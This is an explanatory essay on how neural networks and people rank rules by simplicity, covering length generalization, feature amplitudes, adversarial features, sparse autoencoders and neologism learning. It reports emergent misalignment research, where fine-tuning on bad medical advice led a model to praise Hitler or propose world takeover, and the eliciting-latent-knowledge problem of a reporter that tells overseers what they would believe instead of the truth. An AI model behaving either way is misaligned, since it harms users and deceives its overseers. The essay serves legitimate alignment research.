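RASP-L may succeed because its designers built it around known failures, so the better evidence comes from changes they made to the tasks. One change had transformers record the running parity, which takes a short program, and most runs trained on strings longer than about 35 bits reached perfect accuracy at 50 bits. Another had them write out intermediate steps when finding the most frequent symbol. This format looked natural to people but needed a longer program than the original task, and the transformers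 did worse with it.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) predicted that a large transformer with random weights would mix many computations together chaotically, and so might not easily learn a rule just because it had a short RASP program. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) tested a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems. It generalized to longer problems better than an ordinary transformer on tasks such as parity. So even two kinds of transformer can differ in which rules they learn easily.

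Researchers have since made the conjecture more precise, and now mostly use C-RASP, a formally defined relative of RASP that can count. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) describes a theorem that if a task has a program in an extended version of C-RASP, standard transformers will generalize to longer inputs under an idealized model of training. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tested transformers on regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with fixed memory can recognize. The transformers reliably generalized to longer strings when the language had a C-RASP program. On the other languages, their accuracy collapsed soon after strings exceeded the training length.

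These results concern whether a program exists, not how short it is. One drawback is that no computable formula can give the length of training examples needed for C-RASP programs in general, as *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves. For transformers with fixed numerical precision there is a formula, but the length it gives can grow exponentially. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) obtains a slower-growing, polynomial bound by measuring strings after compressing their repeated parts. Researchers can now predict fairly well which rules a transformer will extend to longer inputs, at least on small formal tasks. Their predictions use a vocabulary designed for transformers, in which some rules that are short in English have no program.

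### Once the network has features

Learned simplicity can differ between two networks of the same design, because it depends on what each has already learned. The smallest case needs only two features. Suppose a network has one feature that takes the value +10 or −10 and another that takes +1 or −1. In every training example they have the same sign, and the label is that sign. The output is w₁ times the first feature plus w₂ times the second, so the labels require

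10w₁ + w₂ = 1.

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. A rule that uses only the larger feature has w₁ = 1/10, so the sum of its squared weights is 1/100. A rule that uses only the smaller feature has w₂ = 1, so its sum is 1. The solution with the smallest sum, 1/101, uses both features, with w₁ = 10/101 and w₂ = 1/101. Ordinary training reaches this solution without any penalty on large weights. Each step changes the two weights in the ratio 10 to 1, so weights that start at zero keep that ratio until the error disappears.

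When the features conflict, with the larger at +10 and the smaller at −1, the output is 100/101 − 1/101 = 99/101, almost what the larger feature would give alone. Ten times the amplitude gives the larger feature a hundred times the influence. The calculation doesn't depend on what the features mean. In the earlier pictures of wolves and foxes, the larger feature might be the background and the smaller one the animal. A second network with the amplitudes reversed would have the same information and give the opposite answer.

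These two rules have the same description length, since each mentions one feature. But small weights and short programs may be closely related when all of the network's weights are counted. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping all of a network's weights small is already a very strong prior in favour of algorithmically simple functions. That count includes the weights that build the features. In the example above the features already exist, so their amplitudes determine which rule is simpler for the network.

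Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, makes a related distinction in *Scheming AIs* (2023) between how difficult a concept is to represent and how difficult it is to point to. A capable AI system needs many concepts to model the world. If training gives it a goal or rule that uses one of them, training only has to connect that concept to the system's behaviour. "Marriage" takes much longer to define than "red", but a system that already represents both may be able to point to one about as easily as the other. In the example, the pointers are the weights of 1/10 and 1. So when an AI already has the concept we intend, a long definition may not be a disadvantage, but training can still favour an unintended concept with a greater amplitude.

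A network's features may also include combinations that people would never name. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Sam Marks (2024) used *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of a model's internal activity fitted to predict some property of the text. The probes could recover the XOR of two seemingly unrelated properties, such as whether a statement is true and whether an irrelevant word appears beside it. If someone fits a probe for truth using only text without the irrelevant word, the labels fit both truth and the XOR. The two differ once the word appears, just as the lamp and the downstairs switch disagree once the upstairs switch is up.

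There is a dispute about what this means. Language models might really compute large numbers of such combinations. Or the probes may be detecting a by-product. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let w be +1 if the word is present and −1 if it is not. Suppose the model represents truth along a direction **u** in its activity, but the direction shifts slightly with the word, to **u** + cw**v**. Its activity is then

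t(**u** + cw**v**) = t**u** + c(tw)**v**.

The product tw is −1 when exactly one of the two properties holds, so it encodes the XOR. A probe can read it along **v**, even if no later part of the model uses it. On this account, the XOR is present but has a small amplitude c. If truth has an amplitude of 10 and c is 1, a minimum-norm probe will still follow truth, with the same 99/101 as before. We therefore can't infer much about whether a model will use a strange feature to extend a concept just from finding that feature in the model. We would also need to compare its amplitude with that of the ordinary feature.

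Training can teach a network to prefer some classes of rules over others. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports on transformers trained on tasks of several levels of complexity. Given examples of a new task in their input, the transformers consistently picked the simplest level that could account for the examples, without any further change to their weights. The researchers defined the levels, so the transformers' preference matched a human idea of simplicity by design.

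### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of a language model extending a rule too far is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one kind of bad behaviour makes the model behave badly in general. Soligo and colleagues (2026) studied it by *fine-tuning* a language model, which means training it further on a small, specialised data set. Data sets that cause the effect include insecure code and harmful advice about medicine, finance or sport. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice in about 60 per cent of its answers to medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions. Some answers from such models praised Hitler or proposed taking over the world. Experts surveyed before the first publication on the effect did not predict it.

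The training data fit both a general rule (behave badly) and a narrow one (give bad advice about medicine). Soligo and colleagues tried to make the model learn the narrow rule by mixing in good advice on other subjects. When bad medical advice made up one sixth of the data, the model still became generally misaligned. The general misbehaviour disappeared only when they diluted the bad advice 1 to 12, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

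The team succeeded by directly penalizing changes to the model's answers on other subjects. They measured these changes by *KL divergence*, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. A model trained with this penalty gave bad advice on up to 65 per cent of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones. So the model could represent the narrow rule, and the team could compare it with the general one. They made this comparison for three kinds of small addition to the original model, the smallest being a single vector added to its activity in one layer.

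To measure efficiency, they scaled each addition up and down and recorded the loss on the medical data at each size. The narrow solutions typically had to be larger to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than that of the general ones. To measure stability, they replaced part of the addition x with random noise y at right angles to it, giving √(1 − ε²)x + εy. The narrow solution's loss rose more at every noise level ε. Finally, they removed the penalty from a model that had already learned the narrow rule and continued the medical training, and the model returned to the general solution.

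This looks much like the minimum-norm example, with general misalignment as the feature of amplitude 10. Even on medical questions, the general solution changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much as the narrow one, as measured by KL divergence, which supports the comparison. The team suggest that the model represents misalignment along a direction with an unusually large effect on what it writes.

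The effect occurs with more than one data set. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sport on 168 questions from other fields, asking each question eight times. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively. Most of their answers were still acceptable, so "behave badly" only roughly describes what the models learned.

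Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence than it first appears that language models rank rules in an alien order. "Behave badly" is short in English too, and "behave badly when the question is about medicine" contains the same instruction with a condition added. By description length, a person would also rank the general rule first. Even the origin of the data is short to describe in English, since another language model wrote the bad advice when prompted for subtle misalignment. The experts may have gone wrong because they didn't expect training to follow description length at all. People who see a set of examples about medicine usually assume that whoever chose them meant something about medicine.

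The model may still differ from people here. Bad medical advice also fits "be careless" and "be ill-informed", which are about as short as "be malicious", and neither would lead a person to expect praise for Hitler. Soligo and colleagues point out that people don't put poor medical advice and world domination in the same class. If the model extends one to the other because a single strong feature covers both, it groups cases differently from people, even though the group's name is an ordinary English word. To show that the model's ordering of rules by simplicity is alien, one would need a pair of rules that people and the model rank in opposite ways. The two copying tasks come closer to that than emergent misalignment does.

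Members of the team have also raised a rival explanation, without claiming that it is complete. A model that gives bad advice only about medicine must first classify each question as medical or not. Pain in the jaw, for example, could be a medical matter or a dental one. When the classification is uncertain, the model has to split its probability between good and bad advice. A model that always gives bad advice can skip this step. The usual loss in language model training is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the answer in the data, so even occasional confident mistakes can raise the average loss a lot. Suppose the general model gives that answer a probability of 0.9 every time, for a loss of 0.105. The narrow model gives it 0.95 on 98 questions in a hundred, but fails to classify the other two as medical and gives it 0.01. The narrow model's average probability is higher,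 at 0.93, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.142.

On this account, the narrow rule loses because it is easy to apply imperfectly, and its length matters only indirectly. The available results fit both explanations. A return to the general solution after the penalty ends could mean that the general rule is simpler, or merely that it has a lower loss. An obvious objection to the misfiring account is that language models recognise medical questions very well and could treat uncertain cases as medical. A better test would use an unmistakable condition, such as a code word at the start of the question. If the narrow rule still lost to the general one, misfiring could not be the reason. Informal experience suggests that the narrow rule might still lose, since changing a model's general manner tends to take less data than teaching it to respond to a password.

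Neither explanation accounts for why a model that learned from human writing has one strong feature for so many kinds of bad behaviour. The feature plausibly comes from the writing itself. Characters in stories who deliberately give dangerous advice are often wicked in other ways, so a feature that links these traits helps the model predict the text. If so, the broad rule is simple for the model because people had already associated these traits. Soligo and colleagues leave the question open.

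## What people find simple, and which machine concepts fail the test

To judge whether a network ranks rules in an alien order, we need to know how people rank them, which psychologists have measured since the 1960s. In *Learning and Memorization of Classifications*, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) taught people to sort eight kinds of object into two categories. The objects differed in three features, such as colour, shape and size, each with two values. There are 70 ways to put four of the eight into a category, but only six types remain if we ignore which feature is which and which value is which.

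| Type | Example of a category | Literals in the shortest rule | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | black | 1 | easiest |
| II | black squares and white triangles | 4 | second easiest |
| III | black if large, square if small | 4 | middle |
| IV | at least two of black, square and large | 5 | middle |
| V | black, except that large squares must be white | 6 | middle |
| VI | an odd number of black, square and large | 10 | hardest |

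The rules use only "and", "or" and "not", as in the staircase example. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (Feldman, 2000) tested 41 types of category and concluded that difficulty rises in proportion to the length of the shortest rule. Feldman counted six literals each for types III, IV and V, and his counts matched people's order of difficulty exactly. But the table has shorter rules for types III and IV, and by its counts type III should be as easy as type II.

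If we added XOR as a connective and counted it the same as "and", type II would need only two literals, which fits the ease with which people learned it. But type VI would need only three, fewer than type III or IV, even though people found it the hardest of all. So we can't work out from logic alone which connectives people think with.

In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) predicted how learning should proceed under different sets of mental primitives and compared these predictions with how people learned rules from examples in experiments. The set that fit best had more connectives than logic requires, along with quantifiers such as "every" and "some" that range over objects but not over sets of objects. A smaller set can express the same rules, but at very different lengths. With "not both" as the only connective, "black and square" takes four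 literals instead of two.

The six types also allow a rough comparison with transformers, which favour rules of low average sensitivity. The average sensitivity is 2 for type II and 1.5 for types III and IV, so a learner guided only by sensitivity would find type II harder than the other two. Shepard and colleagues found that people learn type II more easily than the other two. The comparison is suggestive at most, because the theorem about sensitivity concerns long strings, not three features. The human result also varied across the eight experiments in *Human Learning of Elemental Category Structures* (Kurtz et al., 2013), where people learned type II more easily than type IV under some conditions, equally easily under others, and sometimes less easily. People may therefore not have a single fixed ordering for an AI to match.

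### Concepts as regions of similar things

Many everyday concepts don't seem to have a rule of this kind. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, uses Wittgenstein's example of "game". Football and Tetris may share no defining feature, but they are connected by a chain of other games, each similar to the next. Psychologists can model such a concept as a cluster in a space with one dimension for each relevant property, where similar things lie close together. According to *prototype theory*, people place a new item in the category whose average member, or prototype, is nearest. A trout is closer to the fish prototype than an eel is, which explains why people classify it as a fish faster and more reliably.

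Gärdenfors (2000), in *Conceptual Spaces*, proposed that natural concepts occupy *convex* regions of such a space. A region is convex if everything between two of its members also belongs to it. Prototypes produce convex regions automatically when distance is the ordinary straight-line kind. A point **x** is closer to prototype **p** than to prototype **q** when

|**x** − **p**|² < |**x** − **q**|², which simplifies to 2**x**·(**q** − **p**) < |**q**|² − |**p**|².

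The squared terms in **x** cancel, so the boundary between the two categories is flat. A region whose boundaries are all flat in this way is convex. A person who knows one prototype per category can therefore categorize any new item. This would help explain how people learn so many words from so few examples.

The best evidence comes from colour. In *Natural Color Categories Are Convex Sets*, Jäger (2010) analysed the World Color Survey, which records how speakers of 110 unwritten languages name colours. After he filtered out noise in individual speakers' answers, the colour terms covered nearly convex regions. Colour is a favourable case because scientists can measure its dimensions separately from the words, whereas there is no agreed set of dimensions for games.

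Convexity depends on the choice of dimensions, just as description length depends on vocabulary. If we plot the four states of the staircase with *a* and *b* as axes, the two states with the lamp on are opposite corners of a square. The midpoint between them is also the midpoint between the two states with the lamp off, so "the lamp is on" can't be convex. If we use *a* and *d* as axes instead, the concept that isn't convex is the position of the downstairs switch.

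The weights on the dimensions matter too. Suppose a doctor judges patients by circulation and consciousness, with a living prototype at (1, 1) and a dead one at (0, 0). A patient with circulation but no capacity for consciousness is at (1, 0). If the weights are w₁ for circulation and w₂ for consciousness, the patient's squared distance is w₂ from the living prototype and w₁ from the dead one. The patient counts as dead if consciousness has the greater weight and as alive if circulation does. In the old cases, patients had both or neither, so no one had to choose the weights.

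### Quine's defence of human similarity

People might still have good reason to trust the dimensions they perceive. Willard Van Orman Quine argued in 1969 that natural selection had shaped our sense of similarity. In his view, our ancestors benefited from recognising green things but not grue ones, so evolution gave us senses that pick out green. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) presents this as a reply to Goodman, who had concluded that we prefer "green" to "grue" only because "green" is entrenched in our practice, perhaps by historical accident.

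This gives some support to human standards of similarity in conditions like those our ancestors faced, but less in other conditions. Natural selection could test a standard only on cases that arose. A standard that agreed with ours on those cases but differed on ventilated patients would have served our ancestors equally well. Buckner sees little reason to expect that evolution equipped us to predict protein folding or quantum physics.

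Quine's argument also doesn't show that other standards would fail. He expected mature sciences to gradually abandon our innate sense of similarity, and Buckner points out that a pragmatist like Quine should welcome unnatural features if they predict better. But our sense of similarity, like our vocabulary, may still be the right guide to human concepts, whether or not it is useful in science.

### Gerrymandered or merely unfamiliar

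We might gladly adopt a concept even if its rule is long in our vocabulary. The rule for "the lamp is on" takes four literals when written in terms of the two switches, but anyone can learn the concept from a couple of examples by looking at the lamp, and can use it to decide whether to bring a torch. An *unfamiliar concept* is one that people lack but could learn from few examples and use widely once they had a word for it. A gerrymandered concept is still a patchwork of cases after it has been named.

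Length can't separate the two, because a new word makes any concept short, but it can measure whether the word is worth having. The machine on the staircase could define *b* in 8 bits and then use it for 2 bits each time. If the machine uses *b* only once, the total is longer with the word than without it (10 bits against 8), but from the second use on it is shorter (12 against 16). A word for an arbitrary collection of cases would rarely be used twice. Such a collection would also be hard to teach, since it has no pattern for a learner to exploit.

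Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and AI systems need new words for each other's concepts. Their account of successful words fits this test. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to reuse, and a word as general as "thing" conveys little. They add that a concept has to be within the learner's reach, an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky.

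Whether someone can learn a concept depends on what they already know. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a person who has never seen an avocado can usually learn the concept from a few examples or a short description, while teaching "horse" to people with no experience of horses takes much more. Hu's formal theory treats the teacher's message as a small seed from which the learner reconstructs the rest, so a shorter message requires more computation from the learner. An expert might therefore be able to learn an unfamiliar machine concept that a beginner could not.

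When researchers find a strange concept in a machine, the machine may not actually use it. Researchers often study networks with tools that also learn from data and so have their own inductive bias, which means a patchwork concept might come from the tool rather than the network.

### Image features that people can't see

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. In one well-known case, a change too small for people to see made a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that such networks were using real but fragile patterns. Researchers had first suspected that the networks had fitted noise in their training pictures.

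A pattern can be invisible to people and still predict well. Suppose each of 10,000 pixels is on average 0.03 brighter than a neutral level in pictures of cats and 0.03 darker in pictures of dogs, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. One pixel is almost useless for telling cats from dogs, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign identifies the animal correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. Shifting every pixel by 0.06 toward the other animal's average makes the sign wrong 99.9 per cent of the time, although the shift is small compared with each pixel's random variation.

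Ilyas and colleagues define the usefulness of a feature f as the average of y·f(x), where y is +1 or −1 depending on the class of the picture x, and f has mean 0 and variance 1. They call the feature robust if this average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each picture. When f is the average of the pixels, its usefulness is about 0.95, but an adversarial change of 0.06 lowers it to −0.95. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using such a feature.

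The team tested this by building a training set whose labels looked wrong to people. They altered each picture imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, chosen at random, and then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". New networks trained on these pictures classified ordinary, correctly labelled pictures surprisingly well. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, they were right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for networks with normal training. On a version of the larger ImageNet collection, they were right 87.9 per cent of the time, compared with 96.6 per cent for networks with normal training.

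A small amount of visible information might have leaked into the altered pictures. To address this, a second version of the experiment relabels each class by a fixed rule, for example always labelling dogs as cats. A network that relied on visible features would learn to call dogs cats, and so would fail on ordinary pictures. The new networks still scored 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent on ImageNet, so they must have relied heavily on features that people can't see.

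The networks use these features to classify pictures. The evidence is their accuracy on ordinary pictures, which can be measured without interpreting the networks, so the features' oddity doesn't come from an interpretation tool. Networks of different designs also share the features. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on altered pictures made with one network, the designs that learned most from the pictures were also the ones that the original network's adversarial examples fooled most often. Ilyas and colleagues note, however, that Nakkiran constructed some adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature.

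Buckner replied that prediction alone doesn't settle whether such a feature is a real property of the world. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light was, but the lens helped to create it. The invisible features could be similar artefacts of how networks process pictures, or they could be real properties that we lack the senses to detect, like plumage colours that birds see and people don't. He proposed checking whether very different methods find the same feature and whether changing it has effects in the world. The agreement among five designs is a start on the first check, though all five are neural networks and might share an artefact.

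The features fail the test for unfamiliar concepts for now, because people can't learn them by looking at pictures and they have proved useful mainly for predicting labels. But there is no sharp line between what people can and can't see. Buckner describes an experiment in which altered images fooled people who had only a short time to look. In another, people shown nonsense images guessed the computer's labels well above chance. An instrument could also let people see some of the features, as ultraviolet cameras do for patterns on flowers. If such a feature then proved useful for something besides predicting labels, it would count as unfamiliar rather than gerrymandered.

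### A patchwork made by the tool

A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for finding features in a language model. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called *latents*, and expresses the model's internal activity at each word as a sum of a few of them. A latent may be active on most words beginning with L but inactive on a few, for no apparent reason. A researcher who missed the exceptions might conclude that the model has a feature for that letter. The latent's actual extension, "words that begin with L, except for these few", is gerrymandered. Nobody could guess the exceptions from a handful of examples, and the concept has no evident use.

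*A is for Absorption* (2024) calls this *feature absorption* and studies it with first-letter features. A simple case shows how an autoencoder can produce it. Suppose the model represents "lion" as **l** + **n**, where **l** encodes the first letter, **n** encodes the rest of the word's meaning, and the two directions are at right angles with length 1. An autoencoder could use a general latent for **l** and another latent for **n**, both active on "lion". Or it could give "lion" its own latent along **l** + **n** and leave the general one inactive. Both dictionaries reproduce the model's activity perfectly, but training penalizes activity in the latents. If the penalty is the sum of the activations, it is 1 + 1 = 2 for the first dictionary and √2, about 1.41, for the second, so it favors the dictionary in which the "lion" latent has absorbed the general one.

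So the model in this example has an ordinary feature for the first letter, and training the autoencoder to keep few latents active turns it into a patchwork. *A is for Absorption* compared autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection built for Google's Gemma models. It found higher rates of absorption in autoencoders with more latents and in those that allowed fewer to be active at once. Since absorption varies with the autoencoder's settings, the patchwork is probably not a fact about the model.

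Absorption differs from *feature splitting*, in which a feature that has one latent in a small autoencoder has two or more in a larger one. To detect splitting, the researchers predicted a word's first letter from the best single latent, then from the best two, and so on. A second latent improved the predictions markedly for L but made little difference for N. Splitting may be harmless if the pieces are sensible, such as one latent for capital L and one for lowercase l. Absorption is a problem because a latent can look like a familiar concept on every example that someone happens to check.

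### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues developed a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero that appear to go beyond human chess knowledge. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated each concept, and all four became better at solving such positions. According to Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, each had won a world championship in classical chess, blitz or women's classical chess.

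These concepts look unfamiliar rather than gerrymandered. The players learned something from a limited set of positions, which they would have struggled to do if each concept were an arbitrary list. The strangeness was in AlphaZero's play and not only in the extraction method, because an artefact of the method would be unlikely to help a grandmaster find a better move. But the study had only four players, who were about as well prepared as any human learners could be. It shows that experts can learn some of AlphaZero's new concepts, but not how many. It also tested the concepts on positions of the kind that illustrated them, so it is weaker evidence about whether players would find wider uses for them.

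### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried to name a machine's concept directly. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, before processing it. They added a new word to a Gemma model and trained only that word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

With two of their three new words, they taught the model human concepts. One word made it write longer answers on request, which the original model never did at the lengths they tested. The other made its answers more varied. Asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the original model nearly always said 5 or 7, so after 100 guesses it had only about a 20 per cent chance of having named a randomly chosen number. Ten random guesses would have a 69 per cent chance. The new word greatly raised the model's chance.

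The third word named the model's own concept of a good answer. The team had Gemma score several of its answers to each question, then trained the word on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they used the new word to ask for "extremely good" answers, the average score was 3.8 out of 5. When they asked for "extremely not good" ones, it was 3.2, and one such request, for a tiramisu recipe, produced a refusal about hazardous ingredients. The training included no negative requests, so the word had some of an ordinary word's ability to work in new sentences. The concept was not very alien, since Gemma's good answers were effusive and its bad ones were often refusals.

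A larger follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers, using 2,100 examples per word. On 100 new questions, the words closed an average of 92 per cent of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the behaviour in the examples. The figure was only 36 per cent for long answers but at least 95 per cent for each of the other six concepts.

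When the researchers put ten examples in the prompt instead of training a word, the small Gemma model did far worse, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well. The most machine-like concept in the study was "an answer that Gemini finds more probable than a reference answer". With five examples in the prompt, Gemma produced such answers 28 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent with a trained word. So this concept has a usable name but doesn't pass the test for Gemma, and the study didn't test whether people could learn it.

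The follow-up also asked models to explain the new words. One word had been trained to make Gemma answer in a single sentence, and Gemma listed "lack" among its synonyms. When the researchers asked the unchanged model for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash had never encountered the new word, but its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* for brevity. The effect on Gemini shows that the synonym isn't just a by-product of training one embedding, though both models come from Google. The researchers relied on their own sense of the word when they called it "machine-only", and a person asked for a lack answer might also guess that the speaker wanted very little.

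Other strange synonyms probably owe more to the method. Before training, the team set the embedding of the new word for short answers to that of "accurate", and the model later gave its synonyms as "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". They started the word for frequent use of "like" at "single", and the model gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these last four closed more than 5 per cent of the gap when the team used it in place of the new word. The model's synonyms seem to reflect where the embedding started as well as what it learned. But "precise" closed 48 per cent of the gap for short answers, so a synonym left over from the starting point can still affect behaviour. Longer descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83 per cent on average.

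### Compression and detail in categories

People and models could also differ across all their categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 language models with psychological data from the 1970s on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. The data include people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

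The team grouped each model's embeddings of the items with *k-means*, which looks for clusters whose members lie close to the cluster's centre. They scored the match with human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models averaged about 0.45 with their input embeddings and about 0.55 at their best internal layer. BERT-large, an older and much smaller model, reached 0.60. The models therefore contain much of the information needed to reproduce human categories.

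The models matched people less well on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category's name and compared this closeness with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.15 for most text-generating models, while BERT reached 0.38. The team concludes that language models capture the boundaries of our categories but miss much of their inner structure.

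They also argue that models compress their categories harder than people do. Their measure adds two costs:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to its cluster's centre).

I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is, so it is lower for a few large categories than for many small ones. The second term rises when a category contains dissimilar things, and the team set β to 1. The models' clusters had a lower total than the human categories at every number of clusters the team tried. The team interprets this as a difference in strategy, with models compressing efficiently and people keeping detail that supports flexible reasoning.

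The comparison favours the models' clusters from the start. K-means forms clusters by reducing the squared distances between items and their cluster centres, and the second term in L measures the same distances in the model's own embeddings. Suppose four items have embeddings at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line. K-means groups 0 with 1 and 10 with 11, for an average squared distance of 0.25. If people group 0 with 10 and 1 with 11, because of a property that the embeddings don't capture, the average is 25. Both groupings have I(X; C) = 1 bit, so the totals are 1.25 and 26. These totals would be the same even if the model, when asked, sorted the items exactly as people do.

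So the apparent difference in compression may come mostly from the tool. The typicality result is better evidence of a difference, since nothing in the method pushes the correlation towards zero. But it too is based on distances between embeddings, not on a model's answers. A more direct comparison would be to ask models, as the psychologists asked people, how good an example of a bird a penguin is.

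## Translating between an AI's ontology and a human one

Even if different rules are simple for an AI than for humans, it could still describe the world in our terms by translating. It would predict and plan in its own ontology and convert the results into human concepts whenever someone asked a question. A *translation map* is a function from states of the AI's world model to states of the human one. With the right map, the AI could use a human concept even if its definition in the AI's ontology was long and piecemeal, because the AI would only have to apply the map. But it has to learn the map from examples, and more than one map will fit them.

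### Christiano's model

In 2021 Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described this problem with a simple model. A person's world model W has four parts:

- S, the set of histories the world might have, in the person's own terms, such as which cats were in which rooms and when
- P, the probability the person gives each history before observing anything
- Ω, the set of possible observations, such as videos
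- O, a function that gives the observation each history would produce

The AI's world model W′ has its own S′, P′ and O′, but the same Ω, since the AI and the person watch the same video. A person who sees video ω and hears question q works out which histories could have produced the video and reads off an answer:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

The AI should instead draw its own conclusions and then translate them with a map c from S′ to S:

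IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

If the AI classifies plants differently from people, for example, the translation has to regroup the plants before the AI can say how many trees are in the garden.

The AI could also get from its own states to human ones without c. It could take its state s′, work out what video that state would produce, and infer what a person would believe after watching it. This gives an indirect map,

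c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)),

and an AI that uses it ends up giving HumanAnswer.

Suppose a person thinks there is an even chance that a cat is in the room, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone has hacked the camera to show a cat regardless. The video shows a cat. If the cat is real, the intended map gives "yes", and the indirect map gives "yes" with a probability of 99.99 per cent. If the camera is hacked and the room is empty, an AI that knows this will answer "no" with the intended map, but will still answer "yes" with the same probability with the indirect map, because the video is the same.

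Training can't distinguish between the two maps if the developers use only cases where people are sure of the answer and right. The video isn't misleading in those cases, so both maps give the correct label. The machine on the staircase had the same problem, because it was given labels only while the upstairs switch was down.

The choice therefore depends on inductive bias. If training favours short descriptions, we compare what each policy must specify. Both need the AI's world model and an understanding of the questions, but the intended policy also needs c, while the indirect one needs the person's P and O. Suppose this human model takes 10,000 bits and covers 20 concepts. If each concept takes 100 bits to define in the AI's ontology, c takes 2,000 bits and the intended policy is shorter. If the AI's ontology is stranger and each definition takes 1,000 bits, c takes 20,000 bits and the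 indirect policy is shorter.

Christiano's comparison allows that an AI that already has W′ could specify W in fewer bits, because W and W′ describe the same world and should agree about ordinary videos. Choosing c would also largely determine W. The question is then whether choosing c is a more efficient way to find W than searching for a simple model that predicts well. People may have learned their world model by something like that search, in which case a preference for simple models would be close to the best way to find it. Christiano saw no particular reason to expect the same of a preference for simple maps.

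He doubted this argument because he did not think human cognition works as the model describes and was not very confident that the intended policy is more complex. He also wanted someone to work through concrete examples. Training an AI on human writing complicates the comparison further. The AI may already have features for what people would believe, and would then only need to point to them. But it may also have features for the human concepts themselves, which would make c simple to specify too.

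### The direct translator and the human simulator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) developed the model into a research problem. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Another part, the *reporter*, uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions. The predictor might forecast that the camera will show the diamond on its pedestal because it has calculated that a thief will tamper with the camera. The problem is how to train the reporter to mention the thief in its answers.

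In the main test case, the person and the predictor both reason with *Bayes nets*, which are diagrams of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person has a single variable for where the diamond is. A *direct translator* computes the person's variable from the predictor's, by finding the point where the diamond is and checking whether it lies inside the vault. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude from them. These two reporters correspond to c and c*.

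The reporters have the same loss on questions that people answer correctly. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues considered ways to get better labels, such as having the person who operates the vault try to fool onlookers and then label what really happened. But a reporter that simulated a better-informed person would match those labels too. Labels from people with AI assistants have the same weakness if the predictor uses a fact that even the assisted people don't know.

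*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* therefore looks for a penalty or reward that would favour the direct translator over the human simulator when both fit the labels. It treats the search as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case where it would fail. One conceivable failure defeats a proposal, even if it is unlikely. The methods below might therefore work in practice, even though the counterexamples show that they are not guaranteed to.

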